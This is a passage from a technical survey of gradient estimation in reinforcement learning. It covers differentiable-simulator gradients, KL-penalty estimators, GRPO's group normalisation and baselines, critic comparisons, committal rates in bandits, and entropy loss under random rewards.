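Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, tested that suggestion. They first repeated the earlier tasks and found that the mixing method needed a lot of tuning. They used values of γ from 0.005 to 10 million or more. With few samples, ε tended to exceed γ, so the method used only the zeroth-order estimate, even on smooth tasks where the first-order estimate was far better.

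Their replacement, DDCG, checks whether the derivatives vary enough to account for the variation in the rewards. It trusts inverse-variance weighting only if

v₁ + allowance ≥ 2(1 − c)·Var(f)/σ² − 2|g₁|²,

where v₁ is the sample variance of the derivatives, the allowance covers sampling error in v₁, and c sets how far the reward may depart from a quadratic. With c = 0 and no allowance, the two sides are equal for a parabola centred on θ. If the test fails, DDCG sets α to 0.

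The test works well on the ramp example. In a batch with no throws on the ramp, v₁ and g₁ are both 0, but about half the rewards are 0 and half are 1, so Var(f) is about 0.25. With c = 0.3, the right-hand side is about 2.2. The usual chi-squared allowance is proportional to v₁, so it is also 0, and the test fails, as it should. In a batch with one throw on the ramp, v₁ is 10,000 and the test passes, but inverse-variance weighting then gives the first-order estimate almost no weight.

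A jump can still go undetected if the rest of the reward is strongly curved. Adding a parabola with curvature 7 to the ramp example makes the derivatives vary enough to pass the test.

DDCG used c = 0.3 on all the earlier tasks, and performance on the optimisation tasks hardly changed when c ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. It did as well as the older mixture or better, and kept working with small batches, partly because it doesn't use the noisy zeroth-order samples to look for jumps. In a simple linear problem with d dimensions, the older test needs about (d + 1)/2 times as many samples as DDCG's test for the same relative precision.

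These experiments confirmed that empirical bias occurs. In the wall, bar, friction and tennis tasks, inverse-variance weighting failed near jumps, while both methods with a safeguard kept improving. Onoda and colleagues had also expected bias in the stiff pushing task, but both safeguarded methods produced weights close to the inverse-variance ones, which indicates that the stiff contact had caused ordinary, visible variance.

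They then ran experiments on three standard control tasks: CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Ant (a four-legged walker) and Hopper (a one-legged robot). They raised the contact stiffness to 10 times the usual value for Ant and 50 times for Hopper. Their method for these tasks, IVW-H, doesn't test for jumps. It calculates a separate inverse-variance weight for each time step and action dimension, using the variance across simulations that already run in parallel. It then passes the combined gradient back through the policy network. Because the weights are separate, a noisy collision at one time step doesn't reduce the weight of good first-order information at another.

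On CartPole, every method except the pure zeroth-order one reached a similar reward. On Ant and Hopper, IVW-H did best. Ordinary inverse-variance weighting beat both pure estimators on Ant and also did well on Hopper, where the more complex GIPPO failed. Suh and colleagues' method did not beat ordinary inverse-variance weighting on either task at any γ from 10 to a million. Onoda and colleagues argue that some value of γ should have helped if hidden bias had been the main problem, and they conclude that variance matters more in these tasks.

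The success of IVW-H is good evidence that controlling visible variance is enough to train these robots. The argument from γ is weaker. According to the paper's analysis, the older test becomes less precise as the number of dimensions grows, so it may have failed to help because it could not detect the bias. DDCG would have been a better check but was not run on these tasks, so some hidden bias may remain, although it did not prevent good results.

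Empirical bias can still ruin training when the best action lies close to a jump, as it does in several of Suh and colleagues' tasks. But it now looks less likely to be the general reason why first-order methods perform poorly on walking robots.

### Averaging over nearby contacts

Work on a humanoid robot also suggests that variance is the problem. *Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies to imitate running, jumping, fighting and dancing. Whenever a contact force exceeded 400 newtons, the simulator ran ten copies with slightly different foot positions and velocities. It then averaged their states, and therefore their derivatives, which reduced the variance of the policy gradient. Training reached rewards similar to those of PPO, a widely used zeroth-order method, with less than a tenth as many samples. The same first-order method stalled without averaging.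 The policies also worked on a real robot without further training.

The better policies show that the averaged gradients were useful. Lower variance alone would be weak evidence of this, since empirical bias also makes samples similar. Softer contact would also have reduced the variance, but policies trained with the softest contact fell in all 20 test runs in a second simulator, while those trained with the stiffest fell in none of 20.

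Aditya and colleagues caution that averaging derivatives cannot generally recover the effect of a true jump, so their method needs contact that is steep but continuous. For true jumps, *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes an estimator that adds a zeroth-order correction to the averaged derivatives. Under certain assumptions, this correction makes the estimator unbiased for the smoothed objective.

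Simulator gradients can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to sampling. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies simulators that stop solving the equations of motion early but compute derivatives as if they had finished. For a stiff chain of masses and springs, the computed derivative was nearly at right angles to the true derivative of the simulation. But in a separate test with softer springs, the optimiser recovered the springs' stiffness almost equally well with either derivative once the solver ran at least two iterations per time step.

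## KL penalties and group-normalised rewards in language-model training

In the example of the ball and the wall, the average of the derivatives differed from the derivative of the average because the reward had a jump. Language-model training can have the same problem without a jump. Many reinforcement learning systems penalise a model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. They estimate this penalty from sampled text and then differentiate the estimate. Even if the estimate is unbiased, its derivative can be wrong, because it leaves out how changing the parameters changes which texts the model samples.

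### Three estimates of one penalty

A model trained only for reward may lose other abilities or exploit flaws in the reward. The usual remedy is to maximise

expected reward − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model (usually the model before reinforcement learning) and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(π, π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over outputs sampled from π. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise.

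Calculating it exactly would require a sum over every possible text. Programs instead sample some outputs, compute s = log(π/π_ref) for each, and average one of three quantities:

- k1 = s
- k2 = s²/2
- k3 = s + e^(−s) − 1

k1 is the definition itself. k3 adds a term that averages zero and usually cancels some of the noise. k2 is biased, but accurate when the two models are close.

Suppose there are two possible outputs. The model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the reference gives each 0.5. The only parameter is the first output's logit. The true KL is 0.193, and its derivative is 0.8 × 0.2 × (log 1.6 − log 0.4), or about 0.22.

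| | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value for the first output | 0.47 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Value for the second output | −0.92 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Average value | 0.193 | 0.172 | 0.193 |
| Average gradient when used as a loss | 0 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Average gradient when subtracted from the reward | 0.22 | −0.05 | −0.08 |

The last two rows differ because the full gradient of an average has two parts:

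∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

The first part comes from the change in k for a given output, and the second from the change in how often the model samples it. If a program uses k as a loss, automatic differentiation computes only the first part, because it treats the sampled outputs as fixed. If the program subtracts k from the reward as a plain number, the policy gradient includes only the second part.

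For k1, the first part is the average score, which is zero. Using k1 as a loss therefore adds noise without restraining the model, while subtracting it from the reward gives the correct gradient. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) proves this and the corresponding results for k2 and k3. k2 gives the correct gradient when used as a loss, even though its value is biased. k3 is unbiased, but using it as a loss gives the gradient of KL(π_ref, π), with the two models swapped.

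Subtracting k3 from the reward is worse. In the example, the penalty is 0.58 when the model samples the output that has become rare and 0.10 when it samples the one that has become common. The policy gradient therefore makes the rare output even rarer, which moves the model further from the reference.

The error disappears if the samples come from the reference model, whose probabilities do not depend on the parameters. Amos (2026), in *On Numerical Issues of Divergences Between Nearly Equal Distributions*, shows that differentiating either k1 or k3 then gives the correct gradient of KL(π_ref, π). Amos also notes that Kimi k1.5 uses k2, while DeepSeekMath, which introduced the GRPO algorithm, uses k3.

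Swapping the two versions of the divergence changes the best compromise between penalty and reward, even though both versions are zero only when the models agree. Suppose the reference gives two answers equal probability, the correct one earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. The best policy then gives the wrong answer 0.005% of the time with the intended penalty and 4.8% of the time with the swapped one.

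### What the choice did in training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used four values of β from 0.05 to 1, and tested k1 and k3 in both positions but not k2.

| Penalty | Average gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| k1 as a loss | Zero | Unstable at several values of β |
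| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 as a loss | That of the swapped KL | Stable |

The runs that used k1 as a loss and stayed stable performed much like runs without a penalty, as expected when the penalty's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra noise destabilised the other k1 runs.

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward did better. For Qwen at β = 0.05, it scored 19% higher in relative terms on college science questions, which were unlike the training problems, and 6% higher on mathematics. For Llama, the gains were 4% on college science and 16% on mathematics. Both versions did better with smaller β, so part of the gap may arise because k3 restrains the model more strongly at the same β.

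The same two versions kept training stable when the sampler was 5 to 20 updates behind the trainer, while training without a penalty became unstable. None of the four gradients is unbiased in that setting, because the samples come from an older policy.

The two stable versions also treat long texts differently. Each token affects the tokens that follow, so the gradient of the whole text's KL must include a token's effect on all later divergence as well as on the divergence at that token. Putting k1 in the reward accounts for both, while using k3 as a loss, in its usual form, accounts only for the divergence at each token.

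In *EMA Policy Gradient*, Zhang and Ba (2026) argue that the per-token penalty is nevertheless better for long reasoning. Their method raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a set of olympiad problems from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%. But it also replaced the fixed reference with a moving average of the model's own weights, so the result does not isolate the effect of the per-token penalty. Shah and colleagues limited responses in their main experiments to 1,024 tokens, so their results do not show whether the per-token penalty is better for long reasoning either.

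Correcting the gradient for a single token is easier. Zhang and Ba multiply k3 by π/π, treating the denominator as a constant. The ratio equals 1, so the value is unchanged, but differentiating the ratio restores the missing second part of the gradient. They also describe an estimator that computes the most likely tokens' share of the KL exactly and samples only for the rest. This reduces the noise without storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary.

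### GRPO and the arcsine objective

GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples K answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. An answer's advantage is

(its reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Subtracting the group mean is nearly harmless, even though a baseline normally has to be independent of the answer it is applied to and the group mean includes that answer's own reward. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that, for a group of K answers, the result is exactly (K − 1)/K times what subtracting the mean of the other answers would give. With eight answers, this is equivalent to reducing the step size by one-eighth.

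Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model succeeds on a prompt with probability p. The rewards then have a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Without the division, the average policy gradient is ∇p. With the division, in a very large group, it is

∇p / √(p(1 − p)) = ∇(2 arcsin √p).

*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) and *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) both derive this result. For a single prompt, the new objective rises whenever p does, so the best policy is the same. Across many prompts, the new objective changes the trade-offs between them. Suppose one update would raise a prompt's success rate from 1% to 5%, and another would raise a different prompt's from 50% to 56%. The second update adds more to the average success rate, but the first adds about twice as much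 to the arcsine objective (0.25 compared with 0.12).

Groups are small in practice, which limits the effect. The next table shows the weight GRPO gives to a small change in p. If GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation, this weight would be 1.

| Success rate | Very large group | Group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 1% | 10 | 3.7 |

By symmetry, a success rate of 90% has the same weight as 10%, and 99% has the same weight as 1%. At a success rate of 1%, most groups of 16 contain no correct answer and produce no update, so the weight stays far below 10.

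A rare success has a strong influence. A single correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.87, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1. This is useful if the rare answer came from good reasoning, but Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that it may also be a lucky guess. On a question with four options, random guessing produces four correct answers in 16 on average, so the single success that gets 3.87 is no sign of skill.

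SignBalance, an alternative to GRPO, gives every correct answer the same advantage and rescales the advantages of wrong answers to balance those of the correct ones. With a half-billion-parameter model, it raised the average over eight mathematics benchmarks from 34.2 with GRPO to 36.6. DAPO, another GRPO variant, reached 36.3. On MATH-500, where answers are free-form, GRPO scored 56.6 and SignBalance 53.6, so GRPO's stronger reward for rare successes may help when guessing is hard.

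Dividing by the standard deviation can do more damage when outcomes are random. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict the probabilities of such outcomes. Standard GRPO made them extremely overconfident, while GRPO without the division left them well calibrated.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the trainer scores a group of similar predictions by their squared error against one observed outcome. Higher predictions score better if the event happens, and lower ones do if it doesn't. Without normalisation, the size of each update depends on how far the predictions are from the outcome, and the upward and downward updates cancel on average when the prediction is 70%. Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes every update about the same size. Since 70% of the updates are upward, the prediction keeps rising towards 100%. Sign-based updates make the same error when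 they find the median instead of the mean.

### Two claims about bias in the group baseline

Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about whether GRPO is biased even without the division. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) considers only mixed groups, which contain at least one correct and one wrong answer. In all other groups, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them. If the success rate is 10% and each group has eight answers, about 43% of groups contain no correct answer. In the mixed groups, the share of correct answers averages 17.6%, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. For prompts with a success rate above 50%, the error has the opposite sign.

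Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, instead average over all groups. They use the mean of the other answers as the baseline and show that the resulting gradient estimate is a U-statistic, here an average over all pairs of answers in the group. Each pair contributes

½ × (difference in rewards) × (difference in scores),

where an answer's score is again the gradient of its log-probability. The average of this quantity is exactly the true policy gradient.

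The two results do not conflict. Yang and colleagues say they do not claim that the baseline is biased over all groups. The example shows how the errors cancel. The true advantage of a wrong answer is −0.1. In mixed groups, the estimates for wrong answers average −0.168, but 48% of wrong answers fall in groups with no correct answer and get an estimate of zero. Over all groups, the average is −0.0875 for wrong answers and 0.7875 for correct answers, whose true advantage is 0.9. Both averages are 7/8 of the true value, so the only remaining error is the harmless factor (K − 1)/K.

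Discarding the groups without mixed results does not change the average direction, as long as the program replaces them with groups from newly drawn prompts. A mixed group from a hard prompt gives a larger average gradient, but hard prompts produce fewer mixed groups, and the two effects cancel. If the program instead keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until it gets a mixed group, the direction changes because very hard and very easy prompts count for more.

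Yang and colleagues propose a correction, HA-DW, which tracks the model's recent success rate and gives more weight to prompts that are hard relative to that rate. It improved GRPO and several variants on five mathematics benchmarks. The average gradient was already correct up to a constant, so these gains are better evidence that extra weight on hard prompts helps learning than that the original gradient was biased. Yang and colleagues also show that dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the error in mixed groups.

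### Rewards that depend on the rest of the group

The argument for the group baseline assumes that each answer's reward depends only on that answer. Some newer rewards break this assumption, for example by adding a bonus when an answer differs from the others in its group. Changing one answer then changes the other answers' rewards, and so the baseline.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out the consequences for GRPO without the division. Up to a constant, the average update raises

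(the answer's own expected reward) + α × (its effect on the total reward of the others).

Let α be the weight that an answer's update gives to each other answer's reward, relative to its own. Maximising the average reward of a group of K answers requires α = 1. Without a baseline, α is 0, and with GRPO's baseline, it is −1/(K − 1). Because this weight is negative, GRPO favours answers that lower the other answers' rewards.

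When a group has only two answers, a bonus for being different goes to both or to neither, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean and has no effect on training. In larger groups of K answers, this kind of bonus keeps (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)) of its proper weight, which is a third for K = 4 and three-sevenths for K = 8. Tripling the bonus corrects the average update for K = 4, but no multiplier works for K = 2. If the reward multiplies an answer's quality by its distance from the others, no multiplier gives the correct update at any group size.

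Gao and colleagues tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model that answered survey questions as a randomly chosen adult from a given country, aiming to match the distribution of real answers. The reward favoured common answers and penalised answers that matched others in the same group. With two answers per group, the penalty has no effect under GRPO, so the model should learn to always give the most common answer.

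| Method | Squared error, K = 2 | Squared error, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The untrained model's error was 0.20, so GRPO with two answers made it much worse. At least 90% of that model's samples agreed on 97% of the test items. Training without a group baseline gave an error of 0.13, between GRPO and Team-GRPO, as the theory predicts.

The proposed remedy, Team-GRPO, credits each answer with the change it makes to the group's mean reward, using a baseline computed as if the answer were absent. This sets α to 1. For groups of four or more, the gradient has 1.1 to 2.1 times the variance of the version that uses the mean of the other answers as its baseline.

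In a second test, on open-ended prompts with two answers per group, the number of distinct answers among ten samples fell from 4.33 to 2.65 with GRPO and rose to 4.56 with Team-GRPO. GRPO gave better individual answers, scoring 9.04 for quality compared with 8.51 for Team-GRPO. Whether GRPO's bias matters therefore depends on whether users need one good answer or a varied set.

### A learned critic or a group baseline

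An older alternative to the group mean is a critic, a separate network that predicts the eventual reward from the text so far. PPO usually uses one. The critic can give each token its own advantage, whereas GRPO gives every token in an answer the same one. PPO can also bootstrap, which means replacing part of the actual outcome with the critic's later predictions. This reduces noise but adds bias if the predictions are wrong.

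Zhou and colleagues prove that, as group size grows, GRPO's mean squared error approaches that of an ideal method that knows the true expected reward for each prompt. Under some assumptions, no baseline that depends only on the prompt does better than this ideal method. The comparison excludes critics because their predictions also depend on the text generated so far.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compare the two approaches by the direction of their gradient estimates. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the estimator's average and the true gradient, which is 1 for perfect alignment. Let ν be the noise scale, the variance of a single-answer estimate divided by the squared length of its average. For a batch of B answers, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about

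c / √(1 + ν/B).

Larger batches reduce the effect of ν but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 100, while a group baseline gives c = 1 and ν = 1,000. With 100 answers, the cosine is 0.57 for the critic and 0.30 for the group baseline, so the critic gives the better direction. The two are equal at 1,500 answers. With 10,000, the group baseline is better, at 0.95 compared with 0.80 for the critic.

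Wei and colleagues measured these quantities in simulated control tasks, using about two million runs to get a reliable reference gradient. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the critic-based estimates were less well aligned at every checkpoint after the start of training and less noisy in 66 of 90 comparisons. The formula predicted the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003.

Training results followed the same pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points at batch sizes of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO at 1,024 and 4,096. With a 4-billion-parameter model on longer command-line tasks of up to 64 turns each, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at batch sizes of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048. Longer tasks also favoured the critic in simulation. On Pendulum, GRPO overtook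 a heavily bootstrapped PPO at a batch size of 4 when runs had 5 actions, but only at 65,536 when they had 200.

A critic requires extra computation, but it can reduce the total by making smaller batches sufficient. On the command-line tasks, PPO with a batch of 128 matched GRPO with a batch of 512 while using about 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. At the largest batch, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less computation.

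These comparisons favoured the critics in one respect, because the critics were given information hidden from the model, such as reference answers. According to *Le Critique*, this does not bias the gradient if the hidden information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. But it does make rewards easier to predict, so a critic without it might do worse.

The evidence about gradient direction is also less direct for language models. Wei and colleagues did not measure gradient alignment in the language-model runs, which used AdamW, and the command-line experiment had only one training seed per setting. GRPO also divided by the standard deviation in these runs, so its average gradient need not point in the direction that raises the success rate fastest, even with unlimited samples.

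## Policies that commit to lucky actions

A baseline affects the direction and noise of the gradient estimates, and also which actions the policy samples next. In supervised training, a lucky batch leaves the dataset unchanged, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own data. If an action it happens to try early earns a reward, that action becomes more probable, so the policy tries the alternatives less often and learns less about them. The policy can therefore settle on the wrong action even when every gradient estimate is unbiased.

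### A bandit with two arms

Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, study the loop in bandits, problems in which a policy repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives that arm's reward. Suppose the good arm always pays 1 and the bad arm 0. Let p be the probability of the good arm and θ its logit. The learner uses natural policy gradient, which rescales the gradient to allow for how strongly each parameter affects the policy's probabilities. With a baseline b, sampling the good arm changes θ by η(1 − b)/p, and sampling the bad arm changes it by ηb/(1 − p). The average change is

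p × η(1 − b)/p + (1 − p) × ηb/(1 − p) = η,

whatever the baseline and whatever p.

Now set b = −1. Both rewards exceed the baseline, so each arm becomes more probable whenever the policy samples it. Start at even odds with a step size of 0.5. If the policy samples the bad arm first, p falls to 0.27. If it does so again, p falls to 0.16, then 0.09. The probability of never sampling the good arm is

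0.5 × 0.73 × 0.84 × 0.91 × …,

which levels off at about 0.24. Roughly a quarter of runs therefore never find the good arm. Yet θ, averaged over all runs, still rises by exactly 0.5 per step, because the few runs that sample the good arm when p is tiny make enormous jumps. As with the steep ramp in the ball-throwing example, most runs never see the rare samples that make the average correct.

Smaller steps help a lot. At a step size of 0.1, the probability of never sampling the good arm is only about 0.2%. Chung and colleagues simulated 100 runs of 200 steps with this baseline at each of three step sizes. From the smallest step size to the largest, 5%, 14% and 22% of the runs settled on the bad arm. Any baseline between 0 and 1 removes the problem, because both possible updates then raise θ.

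### Equal variance, different outcomes

The baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient estimate is not always the safest. An example is a bandit with three arms that pay 1, 0.7 and 0. The policy starts with probabilities of about 0.6%, 12% and 88%, so at first it usually picks the worst arm. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so baselines ½ above and ½ below the minimum-variance value give estimates with the same variance, as well as the same average.

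| Baseline | Outcome over 15 runs |
|---|---|
| Minimum-variance value minus ½ | Fast commitment, sometimes to the 0.7 arm |
| Minimum-variance value | Some runs settled on the 0.7 arm |
| Minimum-variance value plus ½ | All runs reached the best arm, some slowly |
| Expected reward of the current policy | All runs reached the best arm, some slowly |

If the baseline is below 0.7, the second arm's reward, sampling that arm makes it more probable. If the baseline is between 0.7 and 1, sampling either of the worse arms makes that arm less probable, and sampling the best arm makes it more probable, so every update is an improvement. Chung and colleagues prove that natural policy gradient with the minimum-variance baseline can converge to a worse arm with positive probability in this bandit, while a baseline between the top two rewards leads to the best arm with probability 1, despite its higher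 variance. Choosing such a baseline requires knowing roughly what the top two rewards are.

Results were similar in a four-room maze with goals worth 0.3, 0.6 and 1, the best one farthest from the start. Low baselines made the policy deterministic sooner, and with the lowest, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal. With high baselines, the agent earned more reward, but its policy did not fully converge.

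Another remedy is to sample actions from a mixture of the policy and a uniform distribution, so that the policy doesn't determine all of its own training data. If the learner corrects for this with importance weights, it converges to the best arm with any bounded baseline. The probability of sampling the least likely arm can shrink over time, provided it shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, where t is the step number. This condition is easy to meet with three arms but infeasible when every possible page of text is an arm.

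### The committal rate

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021) turn this intuition into a general condition in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*. Suppose a learner samples the same action a at every step. The algorithm's committal rate on a is the largest power α for which the probability of all other actions after t steps, 1 − π(a), shrinks at least as fast as 1/t^α. An algorithm that is certain to find the best action must have a committal rate of at most 1 on every worse action.

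The threshold comes from an infinite product. Suppose the probability of trying another action is 1/t at step t, starting from t = 2. The probability of never trying another action is (1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3)(1 − 1/4)…, which is zero. If the probability at each step is 1/t² instead, the product is 1/2, so half of such runs stay with their first action forever.

| Method | With exact gradients | With sampled actions | Committal rate on worse actions |
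|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | Error shrinks as 1/t | Converges to the best action | 1 |
| Natural policy gradient | Error shrinks exponentially | Fails with positive probability | Infinite |
| Policy gradient divided by its length | Error shrinks exponentially | Fails with positive probability | Infinite |
| Natural policy gradient, baseline between the top two rewards | Error shrinks exponentially | Converges to the best action | 0 |

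The first three rows assume positive rewards and no baseline. Ordinary policy gradient is safe because it multiplies each change in the sampled action's logit by 1 − π(a), so repeated successes have less and less effect. The other two methods remove this damping, which is also why they are faster with exact gradients. Mei and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of algorithms that cannot tell good actions from bad ones in advance, no algorithm can both be certain to reach the best action and have some chance of converging faster than 1/t.

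A low committal rate doesn't guarantee learning, since an algorithm that never updates has a rate of 0. An algorithm that is certain to converge may also do so very slowly. In practice it may be better to accept some risk of failure and run several copies. If each run fails independently 20% of the time, three runs all fail only 0.8% of the time. Mei and colleagues suggest that such failures explain why popular methods such as PPO are so sensitive to the random seed. That is plausible, but their failure theorem covers natural policy gradient without a baseline, and PPO normally uses a baseline.

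### How a value baseline repairs the problem

*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that natural policy gradient becomes safe when it subtracts a very common baseline, the current policy's expected reward v. Sampling action a then changes its logit by η(reward − v)/π(a).

Suppose the policy in the three-armed example gives the 0.7 arm a probability of 98% and each of the others 1%. Then v is 0.696. Sampling the 0.7 arm raises its logit by only about 0.004η, compared with 0.71η without a baseline. Sampling the best arm raises its logit by about 30η. With the baseline, the update therefore reinforces an already favoured arm only slightly, but strongly reinforces a better arm that is rarely sampled.

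That factor of 30 grows without limit as the policy picks the best arm less often, so the variance is still unbounded. The baseline works by making the updates less aggressive. When each arm's reward is fixed, the policy's expected reward never falls. It converges to the best possible value with probability 1, with an error that shrinks as 1/t.

For noisy rewards, the theorem also requires a step size proportional to the sampled action's probability and to the distance between that action's true mean reward and v. A learner does not know that distance, so the theorem is more useful as an explanation of why value baselines help than as a practical algorithm. GRPO's group mean is an estimate of v.

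### Drift without a signal

A policy can also lose variety when no action is better than another. The Wright-Fisher model, a standard model in population genetics, describes the same effect. In a simple case, a population starts with 16 individuals, eight of each of two types, and each new generation is formed by drawing 16 times at random, with replacement, from the previous one. Neither type has an advantage, so the share of each, averaged over many such populations, stays at one half. But the share in any one population changes at random, and once a type is lost it cannot return.

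If x is the share of one type, the probability that two random draws differ is 2x(1 − x). The graph of this probability bends downwards, so by Jensen's inequality random changes in x lower its average. Each round multiplies the average by exactly 1 − 1/16, so it halves in about 11 rounds, and eventually every population has only one type.

Two analyses from January 2026 apply this model to GRPO. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, find that GRPO's average update preserves the relative probabilities of different correct answers. It therefore does nothing to maintain variety among them, and sampling noise of the Wright–Fisher form makes the policy drift until it produces only a few. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive noise of the same form, with a size proportional to 1/√G for groups of G answers. In their model, however,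 the average update favours whichever correct answer is already most common.

They disagree because they assume different update rules. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 20%, and the remaining 40% goes to wrong answers. An ordinary policy gradient raises the two logits in proportion to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so the ratio between the two probabilities grows even without noise. A natural policy gradient raises both logits equally, so only noise can change the ratio. Neither rule quite fits a language model, because all its answers depend on the same parameters.

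The genetic model also exaggerates how fast diversity falls. In the model, each round's sample replaces the whole population, whereas a training step moves the policy only slightly. If each round moved the shares 1% of the way towards those in the sample of 16, halving the diversity would take about 111,000 rounds instead of 11.

Noise also does not always reduce a policy's diversity. Updates act on logits, and equal changes up and down in a logit do not change the probability by equal amounts. If an answer has a probability of 90%, raising its logit by 2 gives 98.5% and lowering it by 2 gives 55%, so the average falls to 77%. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate the effect on entropy for two possible answers and small random updates. Entropy falls on average if the less likely answer has a probability above 17.6%, and rises if its probability is lower.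 Genetics therefore helps explain how unbiased noise can destroy variety, but it is a poor guide to whether or how quickly this happens in a given model.

### Entropy loss in language models

Language models do lose entropy during reinforcement learning, but most of the loss has a simpler explanation than drift. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, show that, to first order in the step size and if updates to different tokens do not interfere, the change in entropy is proportional to

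−E[A × (log π − average log π) × π],

where A is the advantage and π the probability of the sampled token. If the model already tends to favour the tokens that earn rewards, this is negative. Entropy then falls even when the samples come from exactly the current policy, without any of the sampler mismatch behind the sign law for entropy. The effect is proportional to the step size, while the effect of pure noise is proportional to its square.

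Petrenko and colleagues tracked entropy and test accuracy for several algorithms. RLOO, which uses the mean of the other answers as its baseline and makes no repeated updates on old samples, kept more entropy than PPO-style methods in most settings, though it could still lose a lot. Test accuracy tended to be higher at checkpoints where entropy had been higher over the preceding training. With Qwen3-8B on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, algorithms whose entropy collapsed early did much worse than those that kept it steady. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so these correlations do not prove that losing entropy caused the lower scores.

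Part of the loss came from rounding errors. PPO and GRPO compute the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one and stop pushing the token once this ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. Many programs round the log-probabilities to BF16 before taking the exponential of their difference. The exponential curves upwards, so rounding errors that average zero make the ratio too large on average. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which holds back rare tokens. Keeping the log-probabilities in full precision fixes this. DAPO deliberately raises the upper limit to 1.28 and keeps the lower one at 0.8, and its entropy stayed stable.

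### Rewards decided by a coin flip

Giving a training procedure rewards that contain no information is the most direct way to find out what it does on its own. If every answer earns 0 or 1 at random, the true policy gradient is zero, so any consistent change in the model must come from something other than that gradient.

Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in this way. Its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for training with correct rewards. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models did not show such gains. The Qwen model often writes Python code in its reasoning without running it, and the share of answers containing code rose from 65% to over 90%. Answers with code were more often correct, so anything that strengthened the model's existing habits would also raise its score.

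The proposed cause was the limit on the probability ratio. A token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit of 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so clipping can only block decreases in its probability. A token with a probability of 0.02 cannot rise above about 0.024. The next table shows the effect of raising or lowering the logit by 2 with equal probability, which is a far larger change than in a real update.

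| | Common token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| After a push up or down, no clipping | 0.985 or 0.549 | 0.131 or 0.003 |
| Average, no clipping | 0.77 | 0.067 |
| After a push up or down, with clipping | 0.985 or 0.72 | 0.024 or 0.016 |
| Average, with clipping | 0.85 | 0.020 |

Compared with unclipped updates, clipping favours the common token and holds back the rare one, even though the pushes average zero. The effect requires several updates on the same batch of answers, because on the first update the new and old probabilities are equal and clipping has no effect.

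Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found further evidence that the effect of random rewards depends on the algorithm. RLOO and another simple method, REBEL, left performance flat, while PPO and GRPO could raise or lower it considerably. In a small bandit problem that didn't involve language, GRPO, unlike the basic policy gradient, favoured the choices that were most likely at the start.

### Was the improvement real?

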